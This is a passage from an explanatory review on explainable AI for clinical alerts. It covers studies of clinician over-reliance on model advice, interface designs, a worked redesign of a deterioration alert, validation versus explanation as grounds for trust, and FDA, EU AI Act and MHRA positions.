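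The 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians are a better comparison. According to Columbia DBMI, the students deferred more to incorrect advice, which suggests that experience helps. But physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion deferred to it more, especially when it came with a written explanation. In the preprint, seeing wrong suggestions first likewise led to worse results in both groups.

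Other studies suggest that less experienced clinicians gain more from explanations when the advice is good. In the insulin study, the improvement in accuracy came mainly from the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years' experience. The four seniors had only a few years more, and groups of four are too small to show much about experience in general. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians also benefited most. As the title of that study indicates, the benefit came from correct advice.

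In Khanna and colleagues' study, adding an explanation to wrong AI advice lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 15.5% among the most accurate quarter of students, and from 9.2% to 6.6% among the least accurate quarter. The weaker students lost fewer points, but they had less accuracy to lose. The best students were still more accurate than the weakest when given the explanation, so knowledge still helped, but the explanation removed part of their advantage.

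### Clinicians who do better and clinicians who do worse

An average can hide large differences between people. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in the UK to estimate how far along a pregnancy was from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Each judged 65 images in three rounds, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model classed as similar.

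Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop could easily have been due to chance. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by following its estimates more closely.

The study counted participants as over-relying on the model if they moved towards its estimate even though their own first estimate was closer to the truth, so it didn't have to decide when an estimate is "wrong". Suppose the true age is 30 weeks, a sonographer estimates 31 and the model estimates 34. The sonographer over-relies if they then change their answer to 32. By this measure, participants responded appropriately to 65.8% of the images when they saw only the model's estimate and 69.2% when they also saw the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

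Individual changes between those two rounds were much larger than the average change. Errors fell for six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The second participant said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and that participant's average error rose by 4.4 days.

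Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would improve. Participants who improved were more likely to say afterwards that the explanations had been helpful. With ten people, this could be a coincidence. It also differs from the earlier prescribing study, where doctors' ratings did not reliably show how much the explanations influenced them.

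These results don't establish that some clinicians should see explanations and others shouldn't. People's answers vary from day to day, and with 65 images each, a one- or two-day change in someone's average error could easily be noise. Larger changes are less likely to be noise, but participants saw the estimate without an explanation in only one round. Repeating that round would show how much each person's error changes when the display stays the same.

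## How can an interface fit explanations to clinical reasoning?

Explanations do little to help clinicians reject wrong predictions, perhaps partly because the displays are unfamiliar. A bar chart of SHAP values looks like nothing in a patient's medical record. Designers have responded by building interfaces from things clinicians already use, such as trends, normal ranges and medical sources.

Such an interface can present the model in clinical terms, so that clinicians read its output quickly and correctly, and can help them notice when the model is wrong. A design that achieves the first aim can still make errors harder to notice. Suppose software rewrites "high oxygen delivery, fast breathing, fast heart rate" as "rising oxygen needs suggest worsening respiratory failure". The sentence is easier to follow than the list and sounds like a colleague's handover. But if the patient uses the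 same amount of oxygen at home, it is false, and more persuasive than the list was. In the blood-product study, a clinical interpretation moved doctors further towards the advice.

Evaluations of clinical interfaces often address only the first aim. Sheng and colleagues drew 12 design patterns from the 43 papers they reviewed, such as showing a patient's data next to that of similar patients, and asked 14 interface designers to sketch screens with them. The designers found the patterns helpful, but their feedback doesn't show whether clinicians using those screens would catch a model's mistakes.

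### Linking features to the patient's record

Models often use features that no clinician would recognise. For *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with six clinicians at a Chinese children's hospital on a tool that predicts complications after heart surgery. Its models used features such as the standard deviation of the pulse during the operation, and the clinicians had little idea what a high value meant. One said that finding the records behind a feature by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes.

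VBridge groups features under the measurement they come from and gives each a SHAP value. When a clinician selects a feature, VBridge draws lines to the original records and can shade the periods that most affected the feature's value. It also compares the patient with similar patients who had no complications. A what-if tool resets an abnormal value to the edge of the normal range and recalculates the prediction.

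These links can expose bad inputs. During development, the team traced an apparent cardiac arrest to a faulty sensor. A list that only named the feature would have hidden the fault.

The comparison range needs to be chosen carefully, though. According to the paper, VBridge uses the 95% confidence interval of the mean among patients without complications. That interval measures the precision of the estimated average, not the range where most patients fall. In one case, the comparison group had 550 patients. If their values followed a bell curve, the interval would contain only about 7% of them, and the screen would mark the other 93% as abnormal. A range covering the middle 95% of these patients would mark 5%.

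Cheng and colleagues tested VBridge in two case studies, each with a clinician who had helped develop it, and interviewed two more clinicians. In one case study, a senior doctor first read a child's records and judged lung complications unlikely, but the model predicted a high risk. The explanation highlighted two blood tests. One was carboxyhemoglobin, which the doctor knew as a sign of carbon monoxide poisoning and had never used to predict complications. The other was a measure of red blood cells that might indicate anaemia, and so a greater risk of infection. She then agreed with the model.

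The paper presents this as evidence that the tool supports decisions, but it doesn't say whether the child developed complications. If the child didn't, an expert abandoned a correct opinion after finding a plausible reason for the model's prediction.

The other doctor started from the prediction. He saw a long operation at the top of the list and said, "This is exactly what I expected." He thought a sudden drop in the child's pulse was important, but the shaded periods mostly covered a later part of the operation. He still judged the prediction trustworthy. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that starting from the prediction may encourage confirmation bias, and they leave measuring clinicians' accuracy to future work.

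### Showing risk over time

Several of the clinicians interviewed about explanations wanted to see a trajectory. AICare, the tool for kidney medicine and obstetrics in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, puts one at the centre of the screen, in a chart of the predicted risk at every visit. A list beside the chart gives each feature's latest value, unit and importance, and selecting a feature adds its history to the chart. A language model writes a short summary with advice, and another view compares the patient with a wider group.

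Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten real patients, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. With AICare, their average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, and they reported a lower mental workload. The researchers analysed accuracy only for the eight staff at one kidney department:

| | Right without AICare | Right with AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Five senior clinicians | 14 of 25 (56%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
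| Three junior clinicians | 11 of 15 (73%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| All eight | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the overall one could very easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). The model alone was right for eight of the ten patients. The paper lists five deaths among the ten, but the sensitivity and specificity it reports for the model are possible only if three died.

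Across both specialties, junior clinicians' confidence rose by 0.69 points and senior clinicians' by 0.22. This could be a problem because the researchers deliberately included wrong predictions but don't report how often clinicians accepted them, and the only accuracy figures for juniors went down.

In the interviews' one clear case of a clinician catching an error, a chief physician noticed that the language model's summary had flagged "digestive system disease" when the patient's value for it was zero. Displaying the value next to the claim can expose this kind of mistake. A resident pointed out that the screen couldn't show signs nobody had entered as data, such as swelling or a subtle change in the patient's mental state.

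Interactive checks also help only if people use them. In screen recordings of 12 participants, senior clinicians hovered over points on the risk curve about 2.1 times on average, and juniors about 0.6 times. There were only three juniors, but a tool that relies on users' curiosity may be least useful to clinicians who know little about the disease.

### Asking questions in words

Clinicians using a dashboard have to work out which tab answers their question, while in a chat window they can type the question itself. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compares the two interfaces using the same heart disease model and explanation methods. In the chat version, a language model chooses which function to run, such as feature attribution for patient 42, and the software prints the result in a fixed template. The language model doesn't receive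 the result, so it can't misreport it.

Ten people with healthcare training took part online, but the researchers excluded five because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or of taking part only for the payment. With the chat, four of the remaining five correctly named the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the dashboard, all five named the top feature for the whole dataset. The dashboard showed local and global charts side by side, and two participants said they couldn't tell which chart the question referred to.

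The chat caused a different confusion, about which model made the predictions. When asked to describe the predictive model, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model running the conversation, but the predictions came from a small decision tree. Anyone who makes this mistake will judge the reliability of the wrong system, and could trust a poor classifier because they had a good experience with the chat.

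Participants generally found the chat easier and clearer than the dashboard, but their median trust was the same for both. They were asked to find information and try out changes, so the study can't show whether either interface helps people reject a wrong prediction. It also found that neither interface matched local clinical practice. A participant working in Estonian primary care noted that the screen gave cholesterol in mg/dl, while clinicians there use mmol/L, and that general practitioners don't have one of the model's inputs. All three interviewed participants wanted a tool combining chat and dashboard.

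### Showing how the model did on similar patients

Besides describing the patient or the model's reasoning, an interface can show how often the model has been right for similar people. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 US adults from an online research panel, not clinicians. Participants guessed from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000.

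The team trained a model to predict income, then trained a decision tree to predict when that model would be wrong. Each end branch of the tree grouped similar people, and the screen showed how often the model was right for that group.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, with the model's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
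| Prediction, with its confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, with overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The confidence score helped about as much as accuracy for similar people, and it is much simpler to produce.

Eight of the 40 predictions in the main task were wrong. The researchers chose them so that the confidence score and the similar-case figure were both low for four, which was a fair warning, and both misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, participants in both groups accepted fewer wrong predictions when the figure was low and more when it was high.

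*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article in a medical journal, presents results from a study of 272 participants as guidance for physicians. It shares several authors and a five-condition design with the income study, so it almost certainly describes the same experiment. Its abstract calls similar-case information "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". That is hard to reconcile with the original report, in which people given it accepted such errors more often than people who saw only the prediction. People given this information accepted slightly fewer of these errors than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference wasn't significant.

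Reporting a model's accuracy on similar patients is still promising for hospitals, because it relies on outcomes rather than on how sensible the reasons look. But someone has to decide which patients count as similar and measure accuracy on patients the model wasn't trained on. The income model, for example, was right for 90% of the people in its training data and 80% of new ones.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

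Language models need another kind of check because one fluent answer can mix true and false statements. Atomic fact-checking, which Peeken (2025) and co-authors proposed for medical answers, breaks an answer into single claims and checks each against source documents. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 356 clinicians in which the approach increased their trust in recommendations about cancer care.

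That evidence is about text written by a language model, and more trust helps only if clinicians still reject the wrong recommendations. The checker can also miss errors. *Development and Validation of a Fact-Checking Algorithm*, by Domres, Vladika and colleagues, tested an earlier version from an overlapping team on questions about radiotherapy. That version caught 50% of invented statements and 58% of inaccuracies. A clinician who knows that software has checked an answer may not look for the errors it missed.

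Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the effect of sources that seem to support a wrong answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered written questions, saw a language model's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

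Three physicians each rated the citations for 192 questions, and the majority view decided whether an answer had support. About 143 of the 168 right answers had a supporting citation, as did about 11 of the 24 wrong ones (46%). A supporting citation therefore nearly doubled the odds that the answer was right. The tabular studies lack a comparable figure for how often wrong answers look well supported.

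Following the AI was usually sensible when its answer seemed to have support. When the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right, the AI was right in 121 of 144 cases with apparent support and in 50 of 75 without it. But apparent support also led physicians to give up correct answers. When they had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 with it.

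The citations may not have caused this difference. Physicians judged the sources after reading the answer, so those who already found it convincing may have judged the sources more generously. Also, no group saw the answers without citations.

A tabular alert could have the same kind of links, one to the breathing rate in the chart and another to a guideline that lists fast breathing as a danger sign. Both sources could support the alert's explanation even if the alert is a false alarm.

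### Evidence for and against the clinician's own view

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", in which the clinician puts forward a hypothesis and the system shows the evidence for and against it without recommending an answer. Most decision support instead gives a recommendation and then justifies it. Miller's approach fits the way doctors think of a few diagnoses early and then test them.

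An interface that fits clinical reasoning needs information that a feature list doesn't provide. Suppose a doctor suspects a chest infection but is also considering a blood clot in the lung. Using invented figures, fast breathing might occur in 70% of patients with either condition, so it favours neither. A high temperature might occur in 60% of those with an infection and 15% of those with a clot, so it favours infection by four to one. To show this, the system needs data on how common each finding is in each disease, which some Bayesian networks include.

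Some indirect evidence supports asking clinicians for their own judgment before showing them the model's. In the dermatology experiment, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. The senior clinicians who tried VBridge also preferred to read the records and make their own prediction before looking at the model's.

But showing clinicians evidence for several options doesn't guarantee that they will weigh it carefully. Radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses often agreed with the first one when it was wrong. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain and Lam (2024) gave 32 physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians saw results from a simulated clinical trial next to a model's personalized predictions. Hussain and Lam concluded that physicians may rely too much on the model even when they have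 tools meant to help them appraise it.

Neither study tests Miller's proposal, because in both the system chose the options or gave its own prediction. A fair clinical test would record the clinician's hypothesis, show evidence for and against it, and measure how often the final decision was right. None of the tabular studies discussed here does this. The test should also include patients whose true diagnosis the clinician hasn't thought of, since a system that only answers the clinician's question could fail to bring up that diagnosis.

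### One alert, redesigned

A redesign of the deterioration alert from the opening scene can illustrate how these ideas fit together. The redesign is untested, and all its numbers are invented.

Patients A and B both have chronic lung disease. Each is on four litres of oxygen a minute, breathing 24 times a minute, with a heart rate of 104. The model uses only current values and has no column for home oxygen, so it gives both a 15% risk and lists the same three reasons. But Patient A normally uses four litres at home, while Patient B normally uses one and has needed more since this morning.

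| Part of the screen | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 08:00 | Oxygen steady at 4 litres, breathing rate steady at 24 | Oxygen up from 1 litre to 4, breathing rate up from 18 to 24 |
| Patient's usual range | 4 litres at home, breathing rate 22 to 26 | 1 litre at home, breathing rate 16 to 20 |
| Conditional effect | In patients with lung disease, this oxygen level adds about 2 points to the model's risk | Same |
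| Uncertainty | Of 150 past alerts for patients on home oxygen, 9 came before deterioration (6%, likely range 3% to 11%) | Same |
| Missing context | The model doesn't know about home oxygen | Same |
| Optional detail | All features, with units and times | Same |

The nurse can now see that Patient B is getting worse and that Patient A is probably in their usual state. However, only the first two rows differ, and they come from the patients' records, so the hospital could show those rows beside an alert without explaining the model.

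Unlike the record, the conditional effect shows the nurse that oxygen accounts for only 2 of the 15 points in Patient A's score, so most of the score must come from something else. If the interface phrased the same fact as a counterfactual ("with 1 litre of oxygen, the risk would be 13%"), the nurse could read it as advice to turn the oxygen down.

The uncertainty row is useful for Patient A but dangerous for Patient B. Only 6% of alerts in their group came before deterioration, but Patient B is more likely to deteriorate than most of the group. It would be better to compare Patient B with patients whose oxygen had risen above their usual level, if the hospital had enough of them.

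In this example, switching off alerts for everyone on home oxygen would have prevented 141 false alarms but removed the warning for nine patients who deteriorated. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a similar trade-off when clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Withholding some of the AI's predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians missed more diagnoses.

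Six rows are too many for a nurse to read during a round. The AICare team recommends showing the overall risk trend and the top three drivers first, with the rest available on demand. For this alert, I'd put the trend and the usual range first, followed by the missing context. The note about home oxygen should appear only when the chart mentions it, because staff will soon stop reading a warning that appears on every alert.

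### Developing and testing a display

Developers can learn most about how clinicians reason before showing them the model. They could give nurses and doctors real charts and ask what they would do next and what finding would change their minds. Cheng and colleagues showed clinicians an early mock-up in the first interviews. This is a good way to improve a mock-up, but it may steer clinicians towards the features already on it.

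The interface should then reveal the prediction without an explanation and record every disagreement and the clinician's reason for it. A reason such as "She's always on four litres" is far more useful to a developer than a low trust score.

When clinicians and the model disagree, someone has to work out which was wrong. One patient's outcome rarely settles this, since a patient with a 15% risk will usually stay well. But developers can group disagreements by the clinicians' reasons and compare each group with what happened to the patients. If clinicians dismissed 100 alerts because the patients used home oxygen, and three of those patients deteriorated, the clinicians had a point, and the model needs work before the display does. If they dismissed a blood test as irrelevant, but patients with high values had more complications, the model may have picked up a pattern they missed. Reviewers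 should also check whether prompt treatment prevented the predicted event, ideally without knowing whether the model or the clinician predicted it.

Finally, the display needs a test that includes wrong predictions. Two trials with language models offer patterns to copy:

- *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases, three of them with deliberate errors in the AI's recommendations, and randomly assigned some to receive prompts meant to reduce uncritical acceptance.
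- NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial that randomly assigned 44 physicians to error-free or deliberately flawed suggestions. Those with flawed suggestions did worse, even though all had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

The first design is better suited to testing a display because each physician sees both good and bad advice and has to tell them apart. For a tabular alert, the errors should be the model's own false alarms and missed patients, shown with the explanations it produced, because an explanation written for an invented error may make the error easier or harder to spot than a real explanation would.

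The mix of cases and the time allowed in a test also matter. If half the alerts in the test are false, participants may be less suspicious than they should be on a ward where six in seven are false. AICare's users spent about two minutes on each patient in a quiet office, while a ward nurse may have a few seconds between other tasks. A realistic test would set a time limit and add interruptions.

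A test of the explanation needs at least three groups of nurses. The first sees only the alert, the second also sees the patient's trend and usual range, and the third sees all of this plus the model's explanation. By the usual statistical standards, each group would need to judge about 170 false alarms for the test to detect a fall in their acceptance from 50% to 35%, and more if each nurse judges several. Researchers should count responses to true alerts separately. If the third group does no better than the second, the hospital can show the trend and usual range and leave out the explanation.

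## Could validation replace explanation as the ground for trust?

A hospital that doesn't display explanations with a model's alerts still needs a reason to trust the alerts, and the obvious reason is evidence that the model works. Validation provides this evidence by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to patients, preferably patients whose records its developers didn't use. This is a better ground for trust than an explanation, but it isn't enough alone, because a model can pass most kinds of validation and still be wrong about a recognisable group of patients, or dangerous to act on.

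### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come before explainability in medical AI, because doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review by Justin Blackman and Richard Veerapen, compares this argument with those of its critics. The review covers 34 papers and finds neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

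Papers on London's side mention acetaminophen (paracetamol), the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery, all of which doctors use although nobody fully understands how they work. Plausible theories can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials disproved this. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats were expected to protect patients after a heart attack, but they increased deaths. Much like those theories before the trials, a SHAP chart that looks medically sensible is plausible but untested.

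Some clinicians take a similar view of software. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert group convened by the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. The group's clinicians were more interested in a model's performance and regulatory approval than in its technical details. Doctors likewise act on a potassium result without knowing how the analyser works, because a regulator has cleared the machine and laboratory staff regularly test it on samples with known values. But the clinicians in the group also said they needed to know which features a model relies on before they could trust it.

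The drug analogy sets a high standard for models. A drug earns trust through trials that compare outcomes between patients who get it and patients who don't. Few clinical models have such evidence. Researchers rarely even test them on incoming patients, as Mazza and colleagues found for sepsis models.

Critics also point out that a drug's effects usually carry over to other hospitals, while a model's accuracy may not. Blackman and Veerapen quote the example of an imaging model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many images taken in poor lighting at a Thai hospital. They reply that such failures come from the model and its training data, and that transparency about its development would reveal them. They are partly right, since explaining each prediction wouldn't have fixed the lighting. But a description of the training data might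 not have mentioned lighting, so the reliable way to find the problem was to test the model in that hospital.

### What each kind of validation shows

| Kind of validation | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| External validation: running the model on patients from other hospitals or later years | The model works beyond the data it learned from | Whether it works at this hospital |
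| Calibration check: comparing predicted risks with actual rates | Of 100 patients given a 20% risk, about 20 deteriorate | Which 20 |
| Local testing: running the model on the hospital's own patients before staff see any alerts | It works with this hospital's patients, equipment and records | How staff will respond |
| Monitoring: repeating the checks after launch | It still works as patients and practice change | Whether the alerts help anyone |
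| Randomized trial: comparing patients or wards with and without the alert | The alert improves outcomes on average | Which patients benefit, and from which part of the system |

External validation often reports only how well a model ranks patients. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged, but a nurse who sees 7% instead of 14% may carry on with the round. Calibration checks cover this gap. A model is calibrated if, for every risk $p$ that it predicts,

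$$P(\text{patient deteriorates} \mid \text{predicted risk} = p) = p$$

Local testing matters even when a model's ability to recognise sick patients stays the same, because the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common deterioration is. Suppose an alert fires for 60% of patients who will deteriorate and 10% of those who won't. On a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, 24% of alerts are correct. On a ward where 2% do, only 11% are. A small local test gives only a rough estimate of this share. If 28 of 200 alerts precede deterioration, the estimate is 14%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

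Monitoring can make a useful alert appear to be failing, because staff prevent some of the deteriorations it predicts. If 14 of 100 alerts would have been followed by deterioration and staff prevent five of those cases, the hit rate falls from 14% to 9%.

A randomized trial avoids this by comparing outcomes with and without the alert. It tests the model, the screen and the staff's response together, which is necessary because accurate predictions don't guarantee better care. Nurses may ignore accurate alerts, and even a mediocre alert may help by sending them to the bedside more often. A successful trial is therefore a strong reason to keep using the system, but it doesn't show that a particular alert is correct.

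### What good validation results can hide

The model with no column for chronic lung disease shows how predictions can be right on average but wrong for a particular patient. It gives every patient with low oxygen saturation a 47% risk of deteriorating, and 47% of them do deteriorate, so it is perfectly calibrated. But one in ten of these patients has chronic lung disease, and only 20% of that group deteriorate.

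Even checking patients with lung disease separately could miss this. Their average predicted risk is 18.2%, close to their true rate of 20%, because the model's overestimates for those with low saturation nearly cancel out its underestimates for the rest. Finding the error requires checking patients with both lung disease and low saturation, which people would usually do only if they already suspected a problem there. Displays of the model's accuracy on similar patients have the same weakness, because they help only if "similar" includes the condition that matters.

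The asthma case is harder for supporters of validation alone. Since the low death rate was real, a model that classified these patients as low-risk would have passed external validation and calibration checks at any hospital that also sent them to intensive care. A randomized trial of sending low-risk patients home could have exposed the danger, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk, whereas the researchers found it by reading a rule.

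London replies, in a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, that such a model predicts deaths under standard care and that nobody should expect more of it. With data on each patient's treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London is right about the fault, but somebody has to notice that the treatment data are missing. Even with those data, if nearly every patient with asthma went to intensive care, the system would have too few others to learn from.

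### Can clinicians answer for a decision they can't explain?

Another objection to relying on validation is that clinicians have to justify their decisions. Some of the papers that Blackman and Veerapen review argue that a doctor can't be responsible for acting on advice without access to its reasons. If an unexplained prediction contradicts the doctor's diagnosis, there may be no rational way to settle the disagreement, and the doctor may follow the machine to avoid blame. If that harms a patient, the doctor's only defence in court might be that the output seemed reasonable.

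Blackman and Veerapen answer that good decisions sometimes turn out badly, so clinicians should be judged on whether their way of deciding met the standard of care. A clinician should consider the model's output alongside everything else known about the patient, and needn't agree with it. This seems right. "One in seven of these alerts comes before deterioration, so I went to look" is a good justification for a nurse's visit. Adding that the alert listed fast breathing strengthens this justification only if such lists differ between true and false alarms.

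Their comparison with clinical guidelines is less convincing. They call guidelines black boxes too, because about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. But poor evidence doesn't make a guideline opaque. A doctor can still read it and see whether it applies to a particular patient.

They also present a dilemma about treatment advice. If clinicians have other knowledge to judge the advice by, they can judge it without an explanation. If they don't, they can't assess an explanation either. The dilemma overlooks the nurse who can't judge the risk but can spot a wrong input at the bedside. Clinicians also need to know which findings the model has already counted, so that they don't count them twice. A list of the model's inputs, the same for every patient, is enough for this.

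Blackman and Veerapen argue mathematically that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is true, and it applies to glass-box models like those Rudin recommends, but not to SHAP or LIME, which leave the model unchanged. However, hospitals choose among models that somebody has trained, and simpler ones sometimes perform better. In the MHRA group's test on synthetic records of 10,000 people, logistic regression predicted heart attacks with an area under the curve of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for a neural network. A random forest did best, at 0.96.

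Some philosophers hold that accuracy alone can't justify trust. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) agree in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, and describe a proposal by Florian Boge and Axel Mosig that medical explanations should be testable and tied to causal hypotheses. Such an explanation could help a doctor choose a treatment, which a well-validated risk score can't do. But an ordinary feature attribution doesn't meet this standard, so the proposal gives little support to showing a SHAP chart beside an alert.

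### What US rules require

The FDA doesn't require every clinical model to explain its predictions. Its current guidance, FDA (2026), issued on 29 January, sets out how software can meet the independent-review condition for exemption from device regulation. The FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the intended users, patients and purpose
- the inputs, with instructions for obtaining them and requirements for their quality
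- a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the model, including the data and study results
- relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values

Most of this describes the model and its validation. The guidance's example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram comes closest to requiring an explanation of a single recommendation. The software fails the test partly because it doesn't show which key variables influenced its recommendations, and also because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or describe its training and validation data. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the legal condition in other ways.

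None of this would exempt the nurse's alert, because the FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the condition. Users are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's examples of regulated devices include sepsis alarms and software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of deterioration. Adding a list of reasons to such an alert doesn't change its status. A product that fails the condition remains a device under FDA oversight, like eCARTv5, but isn't banned for failing it.

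### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act doesn't ban black boxes or require a reason for each prediction. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and, "where applicable", what they can do to help explain their output. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can understand their limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on them, interpret their output correctly and override it. A SHAP chart might help a developer meet these requirements, but neither article requires one.

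Article 86 comes closest to a right to explanation. It lets people ask for an account of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. This right belongs to the patient, and it doesn't oblige anyone to show the nurse how the model calculated a score. It also covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general.

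The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July amendment to the AI Act, postponed Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product safety law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the later date applies to high-risk AI embedded in medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

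The AI Act's requirements for medical devices could also shrink. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equivalent protection. It can then limit the corresponding duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14.

The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it's unclear what patients can demand before then.

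People also overstate what the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires. Blackman and Veerapen describe a dispute over whether it contains a right to explanation at all, since the explicit wording appears only in a non-binding recital. The EU's Court of Justice settled part of this dispute in February 2025, when it held in a credit-scoring case that people can obtain an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them. That right doesn't cover every hospital alert, because a decision isn't automated if a nurse assesses the patient and then decides what to do.

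### What the UK expert group found

The paper from the MHRA's expert group calls explainable AI "crucial" for safe and trustworthy devices, but it reports the group's views and doesn't set legal requirements. The regulators in the group preferred simpler models when they perform about as well as complex ones. They also wanted developers to compare several models and check whether the features each one relies on make clinical sense.

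The group's example shows why explanations can't replace performance data. The neural network wrongly classified one person as high-risk with 97% confidence, and the reasons LIME gave were age over 75, a history of an irregular heart rhythm, kidney disease and stroke, and a high weight. The paper describes these reasons as clinically valid.

Alattal and colleagues also report a pilot in which eight other clinicians diagnosed ten synthetic patients, then saw the model's prediction with its confidence and explanations. They say that trust and diagnostic accuracy rose with local explanations, and raise concerns about over-reliance. But because the clinicians saw the explanations and predictions together, the predictions alone could have improved their accuracy. Before seeing either, most clinicians had judged only one of the five low-risk patients correctly, while the model was right about four.

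At a separate workshop in March 2025, described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants recommended that the regulator consider explainability criteria for different groups of users. They thought global explanations suited regulators and local ones suited clinicians. The report states that it isn't formal policy, and it cites a technical standard, BS/AAMI 34971, under which developers who can't fully explain a system should justify this and reduce the resulting risks. The workshop's findings went to a national commission, launched in September 2025, that advises the MHRA on new rules.

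### Validation to test the model, explanations to find faults

Hospitals can rely on validation as evidence that a model works, and use explanations to look for faults and investigate cases that went wrong. These uses require much less of an explanation than justifying trust in a single alert does. Ghassemi likewise recommends using explanations for auditing.

Suppose a patient deteriorates overnight without an alert, and the review team finds that a missing lactate result lowered the model's score, so the team checks 2,000 other patients who had no lactate result overnight. The model's average prediction for them was 3%, but 100 of them (5%) deteriorated. The model underestimates risk in this group, and the hospital can warn staff or ask the developer to fix it. If only 60 had deteriorated, matching the prediction, the missing test might still explain the one low score, but the team would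 have no evidence of a wider fault.

The search can also start from the outcomes. If the alert's hit rate drops from 14% to 8% in a month, staff can see that something has gone wrong, and they can compare attributions from before and after the drop to work out where to look. They might find that breathing rate now contributes far more to the alerts, and then discover that new monitors have been recording it too high.

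The staff doing this work have time to read an explanation, compare it with the chart and check it against other patients. They also need the raw data, because an explanation can be faithful to the model without showing that the readings it was calculated from are wrong. After repairing the monitors or updating the model, they have to repeat the local test, since the old hit rate may no longer apply even if the alert looks the same.
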